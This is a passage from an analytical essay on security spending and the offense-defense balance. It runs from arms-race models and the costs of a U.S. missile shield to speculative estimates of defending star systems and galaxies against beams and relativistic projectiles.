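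Only the peaceful side of the U applies to powers that already have a strong defensive advantage. Bressler and colleagues conclude that deterrence is then cheap and that anarchy persists but "imposes little cost". If they are right, the case for uniting to save on arms is weakest in a world of permanent defensive competition.

In Bressler and colleagues' model, no one needs to arm if winning a war would leave the victor worse off than not fighting. They call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for much of today's world. In practice, someone still has to pay for nuclear forces that can survive a first strike.

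### An advantage that has to be bought

The model assumes that the offense-defense balance stays the same however much the two sides spend. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more, using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favors attackers while spending is low and defenders once it is high enough.

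Suppose a country's border has ten mountain passes, and a garrison in any pass can hold off ten times its own number. If the country garrisons only nine passes, an invader can march through the tenth, so the country gets no benefit from its ten-to-one advantage until it has paid for all ten garrisons.

In the software case, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with probability q. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which average 100·q(1 − q). As both search harder, this number rises from 9 at q = 0.1 to 25 at q = 0.5, then falls to 9 at q = 0.9 and about 1 at q = 0.99.

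Defense dominance of this kind requires a minimum level of spending. A power that needs only 0.03 percent of its output to match a rival's forces may still have to spend far more to cover its whole perimeter. This minimum is a smaller burden for a rich power, unless its perimeter grows with its wealth. It also complicates disarmament, since equal cuts on both sides could return them to the range where attacking is worthwhile.

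### Many attackers at once

Bressler and colleagues left out alliances, which can nearly cancel a defensive advantage. Suppose ten equal powers each produce 100 units a year, and one unit of defense stops ten units of attack. A defender needs 10 units to stop one neighbor that puts its whole output into an attack. If all nine neighbors combine, they can bring 900 units, and the defender needs 90 of its 100. The share is the same if each power can spare only 30 units after feeding its people, because nine neighbors then bring 270 and the defender needs 27 of its 30.

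This is the worst case, since the neighbors would probably want to keep up their own defenses while they attacked. If every power spends the same amount on defense and attacks only with the rest, spending about 47 out of 100 on defense is enough. Allies help much more. If three of the nine neighbors side with the victim, the other six can bring 600, and the four defenders can match that by spending 15 each on defense.

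The motive for an attack does not grow with the number of attackers. McGuire (2002) pointed out in *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states* that a country can stay independent by making its conquest cost more than any aggressor can afford or more than it is worth. Nine neighbors have nine times the resources of one, but there is still only one country to take. If the conquest is worth 100 to them in total, a wall that costs 10 to build deters all nine as well as it deters one, provided it raises the cost of conquest above 100.

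That cheaper kind of security may not be available against patient rivals. In McGuire's model, the value of conquest includes everything the conqueror will collect in later years. If that value equals twenty years of the victim's output, or 2,000, a wall that makes conquest unprofitable costs 200. Matching all nine neighbors costs only 90, so the number of possible attackers matters again. McGuire concluded that whether every country can be secure at once depends on the offense-defense balance, total wealth and its distribution, and how long the gains from conquest last.

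A large enough defensive advantage overcomes all of this. If defense cost a thousandth as much as attack, the lone defender in the example would need to spend 0.9 out of 100 to defend against all nine neighbors.

### Arms as bargaining chips

In Fearon's model, states also arm to gain an advantage in disputes short of war, and a strong homeland defense does not remove that motive.

If the two powers contest their disputed issues, worth 20 a year, as in Tullock's model with decisiveness of 1 and no defensive advantage, each spends a quarter of the prize, or 5. With k = 100, each needs only 0.8 to deter an attack, so most of that 5 buys bargaining power. With k = 10, each needs 10 to deter an attack, which is already more than the 5 it would spend on bargaining, so the bargaining motive adds no spending.

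A stronger defense therefore lowers security spending and lets states cut more of what remains by agreement. Fearon found that states can agree to limit military competition only as far as the war constraint allows. With k = 100, the two powers could agree to cut their arms from 5 to 0.8, but with k = 10 they could not safely cut anything.

The bargaining motive might also fade as defense improves, because a well-defended power has little reason to give in to threats. The motive is more likely to persist in disputes over things neither side holds yet, where neither has a defender's advantage.

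### A present-day shield

The United States is trying to build a missile shield, and its estimated cost is one check on how cheap defense can be. A presidential order of January 2025 called for a national system, now named Golden Dome, with interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that broadly met the order's aims would cost about 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 percent of that.

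The Pentagon estimates a cost of about 185 billion dollars over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That estimate and CBO's 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years may describe different systems. CBO had to cost a notional design because the government has not published its plans. The general in charge objected that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

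Even the higher figure is only 60 billion dollars a year, about 2 percent of world military spending in 2025. But that sum would not buy safety from a major power. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect in the foreseeable future of stopping a major attack by Russia or China, which could involve hundreds or thousands of missiles along with decoys and other countermeasures. They report that the United States has spent more than 500 billion dollars on missile defense over seven decades without demonstrating that any system can stop a single long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

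Interceptors in orbit are expensive mainly because, at any given moment, most of them are too far away to reach a missile being launched. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) models how many a defender would need to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. Russia's Topol missile burns for 186 seconds. If the defender needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor that flies at 4 kilometers a second, the interceptor can reach a target up to 564 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers about a five-hundredth of the Earth's surface, so a defender with interceptors spread evenly around the globe needs roughly 500 in orbit for every missile that an enemy can launch at once from one place.

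An attacker could force the defender to buy far more interceptors by building missiles that burn for less time. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that an adversary could cut the burn to only 100 seconds. By the same arithmetic, the defender would then need more than 3,000 interceptors per missile. Stein and colleagues add that about a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so the owner would have to spend about a fifth of the original price annually to replace them.

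Earlier advocates reached the opposite conclusion. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in 1990 that such interceptors would be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that more defense would cost less than the attack it canceled. They allowed 600 seconds for an interception. Stein and colleagues put the time available against the same Soviet missile at less than 360 seconds, and many of the warheads would already be on their way by then. An estimate of the offense-defense balance can therefore depend heavily on a single technical assumption.

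American missile defense shows that a shield can still cost more than it is worth after decades of work by a very rich country, but this may not be true of other shields. Missile defense is hard partly because the defender has only minutes to act and because one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. A power with years of warning, or with its people spread over many small settlements, would have an easier task.

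Defense dominance concerns how hard it is to conquer a state, while a missile shield also protects against destruction. Much of the security of nuclear-armed states comes from their ability to retaliate, which already makes them hard to conquer. Bressler and colleagues note that an effective missile defense would weaken this protection, since a state that could block retaliation would have less to fear from starting a war. Its rivals would then have reason to buy more missiles.

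## Does security spending settle down or go on for ever?

Security spending can fall almost to nothing once rivals have built enough, but only if their defenses last and nobody finds a way around them. Over a very long future, recurring spending matters far more than the original build-up.

### Walls, repairs and replacements

Suppose a power produces 100 units a year and uses a full year's output to build a wall. If repairs take 2 percent of the wall's value each year, the power spends 2 units a year for as long as it keeps the wall. If rivals also find a way through every 20 years, and the power has to build a new wall each time, construction takes another 5 units a year on average. The table uses these invented numbers to show the share of all output that goes to the wall.

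| | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built once, never wears out | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Built once, with repairs | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Repairs, and a new wall every 20 years | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Repairs and replacements both go on for ever here, because defences wear out and rivals invent ways to defeat them. The owner can reduce repairs by using sturdier materials, but it has less control over what rivals invent. Building a wall to last a thousand years is wasteful if rivals will be able to breach it within twenty.

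A race in quality can also become more expensive over time. If each new wall cost 10 percent more than the last, the bill would exceed the power's whole output in less than 600 years. Such a race can continue only if output grows about as fast as the cost of arms.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of whether an arms race levels off is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations, in which x and y are the arms of two countries:

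dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients, a and b, measure how much the burden of a country's own arms slows their growth, while g and h represent lasting grievances.

Arms settle at a steady level if the product of the two countries' fatigue coefficients, ab, exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients, kl. For two identical countries this means a > k, and each country's arms settle at g/(a − k). With g = 10 and a = 2, that level is 10 if k = 1 and 100 if k = 1.9. If k = 2.1, arms never settle and eventually double about every seven years.

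Spending is less likely to settle when there are more rivals. Smith notes that three countries can race without limit even if any two of them alone would level off. For example, if each country's reaction to a rival is k = 1 and its fatigue is a = 1.5, two countries settle. In a group of three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its combined reaction is 2, which exceeds its fatigue.

The cost of a race that has settled depends on what x and y measure, which Richardson left open. If they are stocks of weapons, then once the race settles the countries stop buying and pay only for upkeep. If they are yearly budgets, each country goes on spending the same amount every year for ever.

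Richardson used yearly budgets to test the model on France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. Their combined military spending rose from 199 million pounds in 1909 to 289 million in 1913, according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. When Richardson plotted each year's increase against the total, the points fell very close to a straight line, as the model predicts. But there were only four points, which could line up by luck. The same line would put spending nearly 500 times higher ten years later, so at best it described a few years of crisis.

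Later evidence is weak too. Smith reports that most surveys find limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Budgets can also grow for domestic reasons, such as the influence of arms makers, and the data would look the same as if rivals were responding to each other's spending.

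The main objection to the model is that nobody in it chooses anything. Richardson accepted this, and wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Permanent rivals would have plenty of time to think, so they might see where the race was heading and either stop or attack before it got there.

### Building until a break-out fails

Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models two states that each decide, in every round, whether to build one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out.

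In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms, say 1.5 times as many. When both states have two units, a state that builds a third while its rival does not has 1.5 times as many and can win, so neither dares to stop. When both have three, building a fourth gives an advantage of only four to three, which is too small to win, so both states stop building.

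If the required multiple is r, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(r − 1). That is one unit each if r = 3 and eleven each if r = 1.1. As r approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit and the race becomes permanent. A unit is whatever a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so closer monitoring lets both sides stop with fewer arms.

The states fight at the outset instead of building up if the build-up would cost more than the peace that follows is worth. Fearon found this more likely when the balance favors offense, when states place a high value on each other's territory, and when war is less destructive.

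In one of Fearon's examples, the choice between arming peacefully and fighting is close. Each unit takes half of a state's resources for that round, victory raises the winner's resources by 80 percent, and both states value the next round at 90 percent of the current one. If decisiveness is 1, they stop at three units each. By Fearon's formulas, this peaceful path is worth as much to each state as a steady 86.5 percent of its resources, while building one unit and fighting at even odds is worth 86 percent. If decisiveness is 2, they would need six units each before they could stop, which lowers the value of the peaceful path to 77 percent, so they fight.

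Both states in that example want territory. When only one does, the state content with its borders usually builds a unit and the other gives up. In Fearon's five numerical examples of this kind, at least 97 percent of the races end that way.

Once the states stop building, they spend nothing more, because arms in the main model cost nothing to keep. A new race starts only after a shock, such as a technology that favors attackers or a government with new ambitions. Actual arms races are also uncommon. Fearon notes that statistical studies typically count 20 to 30 involving major powers from 1816 to the end of the Cold War.

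Upkeep makes the peace less secure, as it does in Fearon's 2018 model. Fearon's 2011 draft gives a condition for stability with upkeep but does not fully analyze it. Under that condition, in the example with decisiveness of 1, the lowest stable level rises from three units to four if maintaining each unit takes 1 percent of a state's resources per round, and no level is stable if it takes 2 percent.

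States can also go on maintaining forces they no longer need. Two states might have four units each when a change in technology or aims means that three each would be enough. If cutting first would invite an attack, both would maintain the fourth unit until they agreed to scrap it together.

### Why a longer future can make conflict worse

A long shared future can help rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that it can also make war more attractive, because winning now weakens a rival permanently, and this is worth more the longer the winner expects to benefit.

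Suppose two equal powers share an income of 100 a year and each spends 20 of its 50 on arms, which leaves 30. A war would destroy ten years' income, after which the winner would have the whole 100 and need no arms. If each power is equally likely to win, war would give it an average of 50 a year from the eleventh year on. A power that cares only about its average total would then prefer war to peace only if it looks more than 25 years ahead.

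A long future makes war much less tempting when defense is cheap. If each power needed to spend only 1 a year on arms, it would keep 49 in peacetime, and war would not be worthwhile unless the power looked more than 500 years ahead. If the war also permanently reduced income by more than 2 percent, it would never be worthwhile. A strong defensive advantage would also make it unlikely that an attacker had even odds of winning.

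### After the last invention

At technological maturity, new weapons should stop making old defenses obsolete, and the race in quality should end. This is an inference from the definition of maturity. In the wall example, ending that race would cut the long-run cost from 7 percent of output to 2 percent. In Fearon's model, it would remove one of the shocks that restart arms races, although a change in a rival's aims could still restart one.

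A mature power's sensors, retaliatory forces and moving habitats would presumably need energy and repairs for as long as they existed, because no known machine runs for ever without either. How much they would need is unknown. A mature civilization might build things that last millions of years, but it would still have to replace the fuel its habitats burned to change course.

Each power would also have to match its defenses to what its rivals could send against it. Once there was nothing left to discover, the size of that threat would depend mainly on the rivals' resources and alliances. Once nobody could claim new territory, a rival could become much stronger only by conquest, by merging with others or by saving up resources for an attack. The necessary stock of defenses should then stop growing, though a change of alliances could still raise it. This conclusion is also an inference.

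Mature powers might still fear unknown technology, because none could prove that there was nothing left to discover, or know what a distant rival had recently discovered. If a power thought there was a 1 percent chance of an unknown weapon that would destroy everything it had, it might pay up to 1 percent of its wealth for complete protection. But spare capacity and wider dispersal seem to be the only protections it could buy.

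This fear should fade as centuries pass without a surprise. After n such centuries, the chance of a surprise in the next one is 1/(n + 2), according to a rule of probability from Pierre-Simon Laplace. After a thousand, it is about 0.1 percent. The rule assumes that the power began with no idea how likely surprises were, and that it would have noticed one.

### Out of reach

The expansion of the universe could end some rivalries by carrying powers too far apart to reach each other. Cosmologists attribute its acceleration to dark energy, whose nature is unknown. If dark energy keeps a constant strength, there is an event horizon, a distance beyond which nothing sent today can ever arrive. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning light from galaxies there reaches Earth stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

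More galaxies cross this horizon over time. Nagamine and Loeb simulated this in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* and found that every galaxy not bound by gravity to the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, will eventually leave our horizon. *Issues on the cosmological constant* puts this about 100 billion years from now. The simulations in *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* show that every bound group of galaxies ends up isolated in the same way.

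A power could bombard distant galaxies even where conquest would bring nothing home. According to *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, a rocket could reach a galaxy now seen at a redshift of up to 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only up to 0.65 if it had to return.

The cosmology comes from the literature, but its effect on security budgets is an inference. Suppose a group of galaxies spent 5 percent of its output guarding against other groups for 100 billion years, then stopped. If it spread its resource use evenly over 10 trillion years, only 0.05 percent of its resources would go to security. If it used most of its resources in the first 100 billion years, the share would be close to 5 percent.

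Near neighbors would not become isolated from each other. Nagamine and Loeb expect the Milky Way and Andromeda to merge, so powers based in the two galaxies would end up closer together. Wiblin argues that the defender's advantage grows with distance. If so, the surviving rivalries would be those in which that advantage was smallest, and spending on them could continue for as long as the rivals existed.

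Whether distant powers ever become isolated depends on dark energy, which recent observations suggest may not be constant. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a survey of millions of galaxies whose results conflict with the standard account of expansion and leave a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. The expansion is still accelerating for now, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026).

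Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, used these and other data to test a model in which the acceleration is temporary and expansion slows towards a standstill. Such a universe has no event horizon, so distant powers would never be permanently safe from one another. But the slowdown follows from the equation Ahmad and colleagues chose for dark energy, and observations of the past cannot show directly whether that equation will hold in the distant future.

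## What would it cost to defend a settled star system or galaxy?

A mature power facing a rival in another galaxy would probably need a thousandth of its output or less for sensors and lasers. It would lose more by moving away from the stars to avoid being an easy target. That loss could be almost nothing or most of its energy, depending on what it would have built if it had felt safe. Between neighboring stars, the defender has a smaller advantage and the resources needed are harder to estimate.

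### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A single civilization runs each galaxy, the two are about equally rich, and neither can travel faster than light. Millidge, who is not a physicist and offers the analysis tentatively, considers attacks by beams, relativistic projectiles and invasion fleets.

An attacker could combine the lasers around many stars into a beam of about 10^35 watts, roughly 1 percent of the starlight of a large galaxy. It would arrive without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. On Millidge and Wiblin's own figures, the beam would blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond, though both say it would take microseconds.

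Relativistic projectiles, masses that destroy by impact at a large fraction of light speed, take more energy to send but can search for targets on the way. Millidge expects them to survey the defender's galaxy during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of flight, then split into swarms of smaller warheads. Projectiles travelling at 90 percent of light speed would have to leave about 280,000 years before the first beams to arrive with them.

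Invasion ships have to stop, which can take a huge amount of fuel. A ship braking from 90 percent of light speed with exhaust moving at a tenth of light speed needs about 2.5 million tons of fuel for every ton it delivers. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without fuel, but the drag would make it glow. A braking rocket would also point its exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years. Millidge therefore gives invasion ships a role only after bombardment has worn down the defenses.

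The attacker would fire for five million years before it saw whether its first shots had hit. Millidge concludes that the attacker would spend more resources on the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy, so attacking a prepared defender would make sense mainly for a power that valued the destruction itself.

### Why staying near a star is dangerous

Millidge's beam has a weak point. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

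r = 1.22 × λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array that sends it. Infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer, sent 2.5 million light years, needs an array about 10^11 meters wide to make a spot 300 kilometers in radius. That is two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests apertures thousands of kilometers across, but a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide would make a spot 29 million kilometers in radius. Millidge's figure for telescopes is much closer to the formula: seeing details one kilometer across in Andromeda would take an array about 100 times as wide as the Earth's distance from the Sun.

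The anonymous online critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* raises the problem but puts the necessary aperture at 10^14 to 10^15 meters, at least a thousand times too large. The correct width is less than that of a ring of solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun, so a power that had surrounded a star with collectors would have room for the array.

A 300-kilometer spot would be hard to aim. To hit a target with it after five million years, the attacker would need to know the target's speed to within two millionths of a millimeter per second. A wider beam would be more practical and would need a smaller mirror, about 200 kilometers across for a spot as wide as the Earth's orbit. Burning through a meter of rock takes roughly 3 × 10^10 joules per square meter, which a 10^35-watt beam would deliver over the whole spot in a fiftieth of a second. Repeating this for each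 of 100 billion stars would take about 70 years. If the attacker's forecasts of star positions were wrong by ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun, it would have to widen the spot tenfold, and the job would take about 7,000 years.

If the attacker does not know where habitats scattered between the stars are, it has to sweep the whole disk of the galaxy, about 100,000 light years across. The same beam would need almost seven billion years to burn through a meter of rock everywhere in the disk, or about 70 million years if the attacker used all of its galaxy's starlight. Leaving the stars therefore multiplies the energy needed for the beam attack by about a hundred million.

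Millidge also proposes sheltering a few essential facilities behind a black hole, which would absorb a beam from a known direction. The anonymous critique objects that a black hole's gravity focuses light behind it. The objection seems sound, because an attacker could aim beside the black hole and let its gravity bend the beam onto the facilities.

### Turning a projectile aside

The kinetic energy of a fast object is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light, and γ is a factor that grows with speed and equals 2.29 at 90 percent of light speed. At that speed, a rock of 10^9 kilograms, about 85 meters across, carries 1.2 × 10^26 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in a third of a second, and it is over four million times the yield of the world's nuclear weapons as estimated in Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?* (2013). Much smaller masses are dangerous too. In Korhonen's table,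 a single ton at half the speed of light carries about half the yield of all those weapons.

How hard it is to make the rock miss depends on the warning time. If someone at the target sees a projectile at distance d, the warning is

d × (1/v − 1/c)

because the projectile, moving at speed v, follows close behind its own image. The laser's light then takes time to travel out and meet it, which uses up almost half of the warning. The last column gives the sideways speed that would carry the rock 100 kilometers off course in the time left.

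| Distance when first seen (speed 0.9c) | Warning at the target | Time left when the laser first hits | Sideways speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour | 400 seconds | 210 seconds | 475 meters a second |
| 4.2 light years | 170 days | 90 days | 1.3 centimeters a second |
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 146,000 years | about 20 millionths of a millimeter a second |

Even the push needed at one light-hour would take only about 3 × 10^20 joules if lasers off to one side delivered it by light pressure alone. That is less than a 300,000th of the rock's energy. Boiling material off the surface would push much harder for the same energy.

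A guided projectile can steer back toward its target, so the defender also has to make it run out of fuel or blind it. If the projectile can change its own speed by 1 kilometer a second, canceling that takes about 7 × 10^20 joules. If only a thousandth of the laser light hits, the defender uses about 0.6 percent as much energy as the projectile carries. If a rival with the same energy output as the defender put a tenth of that output into an attack, the defender would need 0.06 percent of its own to stop it.

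Deflecting the rock takes only a millionth of the energy the attacker put into it, although the anonymous critique objects that this amount, around 10^20 joules, is large. The critique also assumes the defender has about 4,000 seconds to act at one light-hour, which ignores the time light takes to reach the defender. That estimate would be right if a laser were already where the projectile was first seen. This supports building forward defenses, since a laser at the outpost has 19 times as long to work as one at the target.

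The defender may be limited more by how many projectiles it can handle at once than by energy. If the attacker put 10^34 watts into one-ton projectiles, about 86 trillion would arrive every second. Millidge thinks a large laser installation could handle hundreds or thousands a second. At a thousand each, the defender would need 86 billion installations, nearly one for every star, and an attacker who sent everything at one region could still overwhelm the defenses there.

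Millidge's strongest anti-projectile lasers draw their power from collectors around stars, and those collectors are the first targets that beams can destroy. A cautious power would therefore need to put enough of its lasers on moving platforms with their own fuel. Millidge does not estimate the resources this would take.

### The cost of keeping watch

Warning time is useful only if the defender detects the projectile. Korhonen roughly estimated that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect the heat of a primitive interstellar probe, heading for the Earth at 12 percent of light speed, at 10 to 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Detection at that range would give 12 to 24 hours before impact. If the probe were moving at 90 percent of light speed, the same range would give 9 to 18 minutes.

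Forward sentinels can give earlier warning. If each had a detection range of 15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 70 million could cover a sphere one light year in radius around a star and give 41 days' warning. If each weighed about 11 tons, as much as Hubble, they would use as much material as an asteroid 800 meters across.

Guarding a whole galaxy with a sphere of sentinels 100,000 light years in radius would take about 7 × 10^17 of them, with a combined mass a tenth of the Moon's. They would give every part of the disk at least 5,500 years' warning. If the defender replaced them all every thousand years and recycled nothing, a billion years of watching would use up four times the mass of Jupiter. If stealth cut the detection range by a factor of 100, the defender would need 10,000 times as many sentinels, and one full set would have the mass of 13 Earths, still a tiny fraction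 of the galaxy's mass.

Fast objects are also hard to hide. *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects* (2020) examines how gas, solar wind and sunlight heat a fast spacecraft, and how large and fast it must be for telescopes to detect its glow. A simple estimate suggests that gas with one atom per cubic centimeter, typical of a galaxy's disk, would heat the front of a projectile moving at 90 percent of light speed to about 1,200 kelvin, hot enough to glow red. Between galaxies, where gas is about a million times thinner, it would reach only about 40 kelvin. A projectile sent from another galaxy could therefore stay cold and dark for most of its journey, but not at the end.

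Another possible signal comes from the faint microwaves that fill space. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculated that a large, fast object would reflect them with a rapid drop in temperature and rise in brightness that no known natural source would match. They had not yet worked out how far away anyone could detect this signal. They also put the safe speed inside a galaxy at a γ below 1.3, or about 64 percent of light speed, because above that speed collisions with gas start to create new particles.

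Clouds of dust are a less efficient defense. A one-milligram grain would hit a projectile moving at 90 percent of light speed with the energy of 28 tons of TNT, enough to damage its sensors and make it visible. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) studies such damage at 5 to 50 percent of light speed and treats protection from it as an engineering requirement for any craft. But a screen as wide as the galaxy, with one grain for every 10,000 square meters, would need 35 times the mass of the Sun. An 85-meter rock would have a little less than an even chance of hitting a grain, and a one-ton projectile would almost always miss every grain, so dust is practical only along narrow approaches.

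### What it costs to leave the stars

Dispersal is probably the largest security cost in the galaxy Millidge describes. Neither Millidge nor Wiblin quantifies it, though Wiblin calls scattered habitats "somewhat less energy efficient" than collectors around stars. The size of the cost depends on how a power would otherwise have used its matter.

Dispersal might even save energy in the long run compared with collecting starlight. The Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its main lifetime. Habitats with good fusion reactors could burn nearly all of it, so the same star might supply several times as much energy. Lifting the Sun's material out of its own gravity takes less than 0.1 percent of the energy that fusing its hydrogen would release. But the defending power has to supply that energy at the start, and it equals the Sun's entire output for almost 60 million years.

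Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release about 6 percent if the black hole is not spinning and up to about 42 percent if it spins as fast as possible. A power that gave up large black holes as too exposed and relied on fusion instead would therefore lose between 88 and 98 percent of the energy it could have had. It could avoid some of this loss by following Millidge's advice to treat black hole power stations as expendable and beam their energy to habitats elsewhere, which would supply energy until somebody attacked the stations.

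Dispersal also slows any mind or computer whose parts are spread across habitats, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Ten billion habitats spread evenly through the galaxy's disk would be about nine light years apart, so sending a question to the nearest neighbor and getting an answer would take about 18 years. Work that fits inside one habitat would not be slowed, and Millidge allows for planet-sized computers on irregular orbits. The delay would affect only work that needs a larger computer than that, and nobody knows whether a mature civilization would want one.

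Idle reserves also take up resources. Millidge advises keeping spare industry cold and dark on obscure orbits so that it survives a first strike. If a power kept one idle factory for every nine in use, a tenth of its industry would produce nothing in peacetime.

Wiblin concludes that little of the universe's wealth will go to waste. This fits defense by sensors and lasers better than defense by dispersal, since a civilization that disperses could make itself hard to dislodge by giving up its best sources of energy.

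No sensible power would give up more by dispersing than it expected to lose by staying put. A power that saw a 1 percent chance of a rival ever destroying its star-bound industry would accept that risk rather than permanently give up 10 percent of its energy. It would scatter enough people and equipment to survive and leave the rest near the stars. The resources it gives up therefore depend on how likely an attack seems, which cannot be determined from physics alone.

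### Retaliation as a cheaper shield

A power can also protect exposed industry by threatening to destroy the attacker's. Korhonen, drawing on the Cold War, suggests that a credible deterrent may need to threaten only 1 to 10 percent of everything the attacker has. On the earlier figures, burning everything near every star in a rival galaxy takes about 2 × 10^44 joules, which is the energy released by fusing a sixth of the Sun's mass in hydrogen. Even if the lasers wasted 90 percent of the energy, a hidden stock of hydrogen with twice the Sun's mass would fuel a galaxy-wide reprisal.

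Korhonen also argues that an attacker could rarely be sure of escaping reprisal. It would have to find every essential target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and have no hostile witnesses. Even if it were 95 percent sure of each, the chance of failing at least one would be 18.5 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 34 percent. The calculation treats the four risks as independent, and Korhonen does not claim to know what chance of reprisal would deter aliens.

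A threat to burn star-bound industry works only on a rival that still has some. If Andromeda scattered its people and industry between the stars, it would have little to fear from the Milky Way's beams, but its own beams would threaten the Milky Way as much as before. Dispersal threatens nobody directly, but it weakens the other side's deterrent, just as an effective missile shield would. Both galaxies might therefore end up leaving their stars, even if they could safely have stayed near them.

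### When the rival is only a few light years away

Millidge argues that defense strongly dominates only at great distances. Between neighboring star systems, or between factions that share a galaxy, the defender has only a small advantage. Attackers can aim beams using information that is years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Defenders also get less warning of projectiles, which are harder to pick out among the traffic inside a galaxy.

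How much a habitat must change its speed to dodge a beam depends on its distance from the attacker. At 4.2 light years, a mirror 160 kilometers wide can focus a beam to a 300-kilometer spot, but the attacker's information about the target is 8.4 years old by the time the beam arrives. If the habitat had randomly changed its speed by 10 meters a second, an attacker with the entire output of a star like the Sun could spread the beam over every place the habitat might have reached and still burn through a meter of rock in half an hour. If the change were a kilometer a second, the beam would have to cover so large an area that it would be only slightly stronger than sunlight on Earth.

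To stay safe, the habitat would have to make such a change about every eight years. With exhaust at 10,000 kilometers a second, it would use up half its mass in about 58,000 years. Against attacks from Andromeda, one change every five million years would be enough, and the habitat would take 35 billion years to use up half its mass. Collectors close to a star could steer with the pressure of sunlight and avoid most of this loss, but habitats far from a star could not.

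In *Colder Wars*, Gwern Branwen argues that space war favors whoever strikes first. Attackers can come from any direction, a single hit can ruin a world, and nobody can stop a large, fast object, which defenders would detect only shortly before it arrived. Retaliation also requires identifying the attacker, who could hide in the victim's own outer system and push a comet inward, or steal a comet from one neighbor to throw at another.

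Branwen's argument is strongest against a civilization that lives on one planet, because scattered settlements leave no single target whose loss would be fatal. As Branwen says, breaking up an incoming object does not remove its energy, but breaking it up early enough spreads that energy out. If the pieces of the 10^9-kilogram rock drift sideways at a kilometer a second, a break-up 210 seconds before impact leaves a cloud that would still destroy anything it hit. If a laser turns the rock into gas 90 days before impact, each square meter receives about as much energy as sunlight delivers at Earth in seven or eight minutes. The energy would arrive as dangerous radiation, so habitats would still need thick shielding.

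Throwing very large objects is also hard to do in secret. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take the Sun's whole output for about 25,000 years. Branwen accepts that defenders might see such an effort in time, and that a network of telescopes with a large laser would beat any plausible fleet. He considers the outcome unclear for a guided asteroid with its own lasers, which only has to last until impact, and assumes the worse outcome.

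Identifying the attacker is a more serious problem, and it should be hardest at short range. A projectile from another galaxy can be traced roughly to its origin, because turning at such speeds takes enormous energy. Inside a galaxy with many powers, any of them could have sent a slow comet. Korhonen answers that the attacker faces uncertainty too. A weak-looking neighbor might be a decoy meant to draw out aggressors, and unseen third parties might decide that a power that attacks unprovoked is too dangerous to leave alone.

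Other writers disagree about how far defense dominance reaches. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if single star systems were strongly defense-dominant, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. In Millidge's account, galaxies have that kind of security, but defenders of a star system have only a slight advantage. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people call space war defense-dominant. He says that if they are wrong, a small share of resources will not be enough for defense, and arms races become a real worry.

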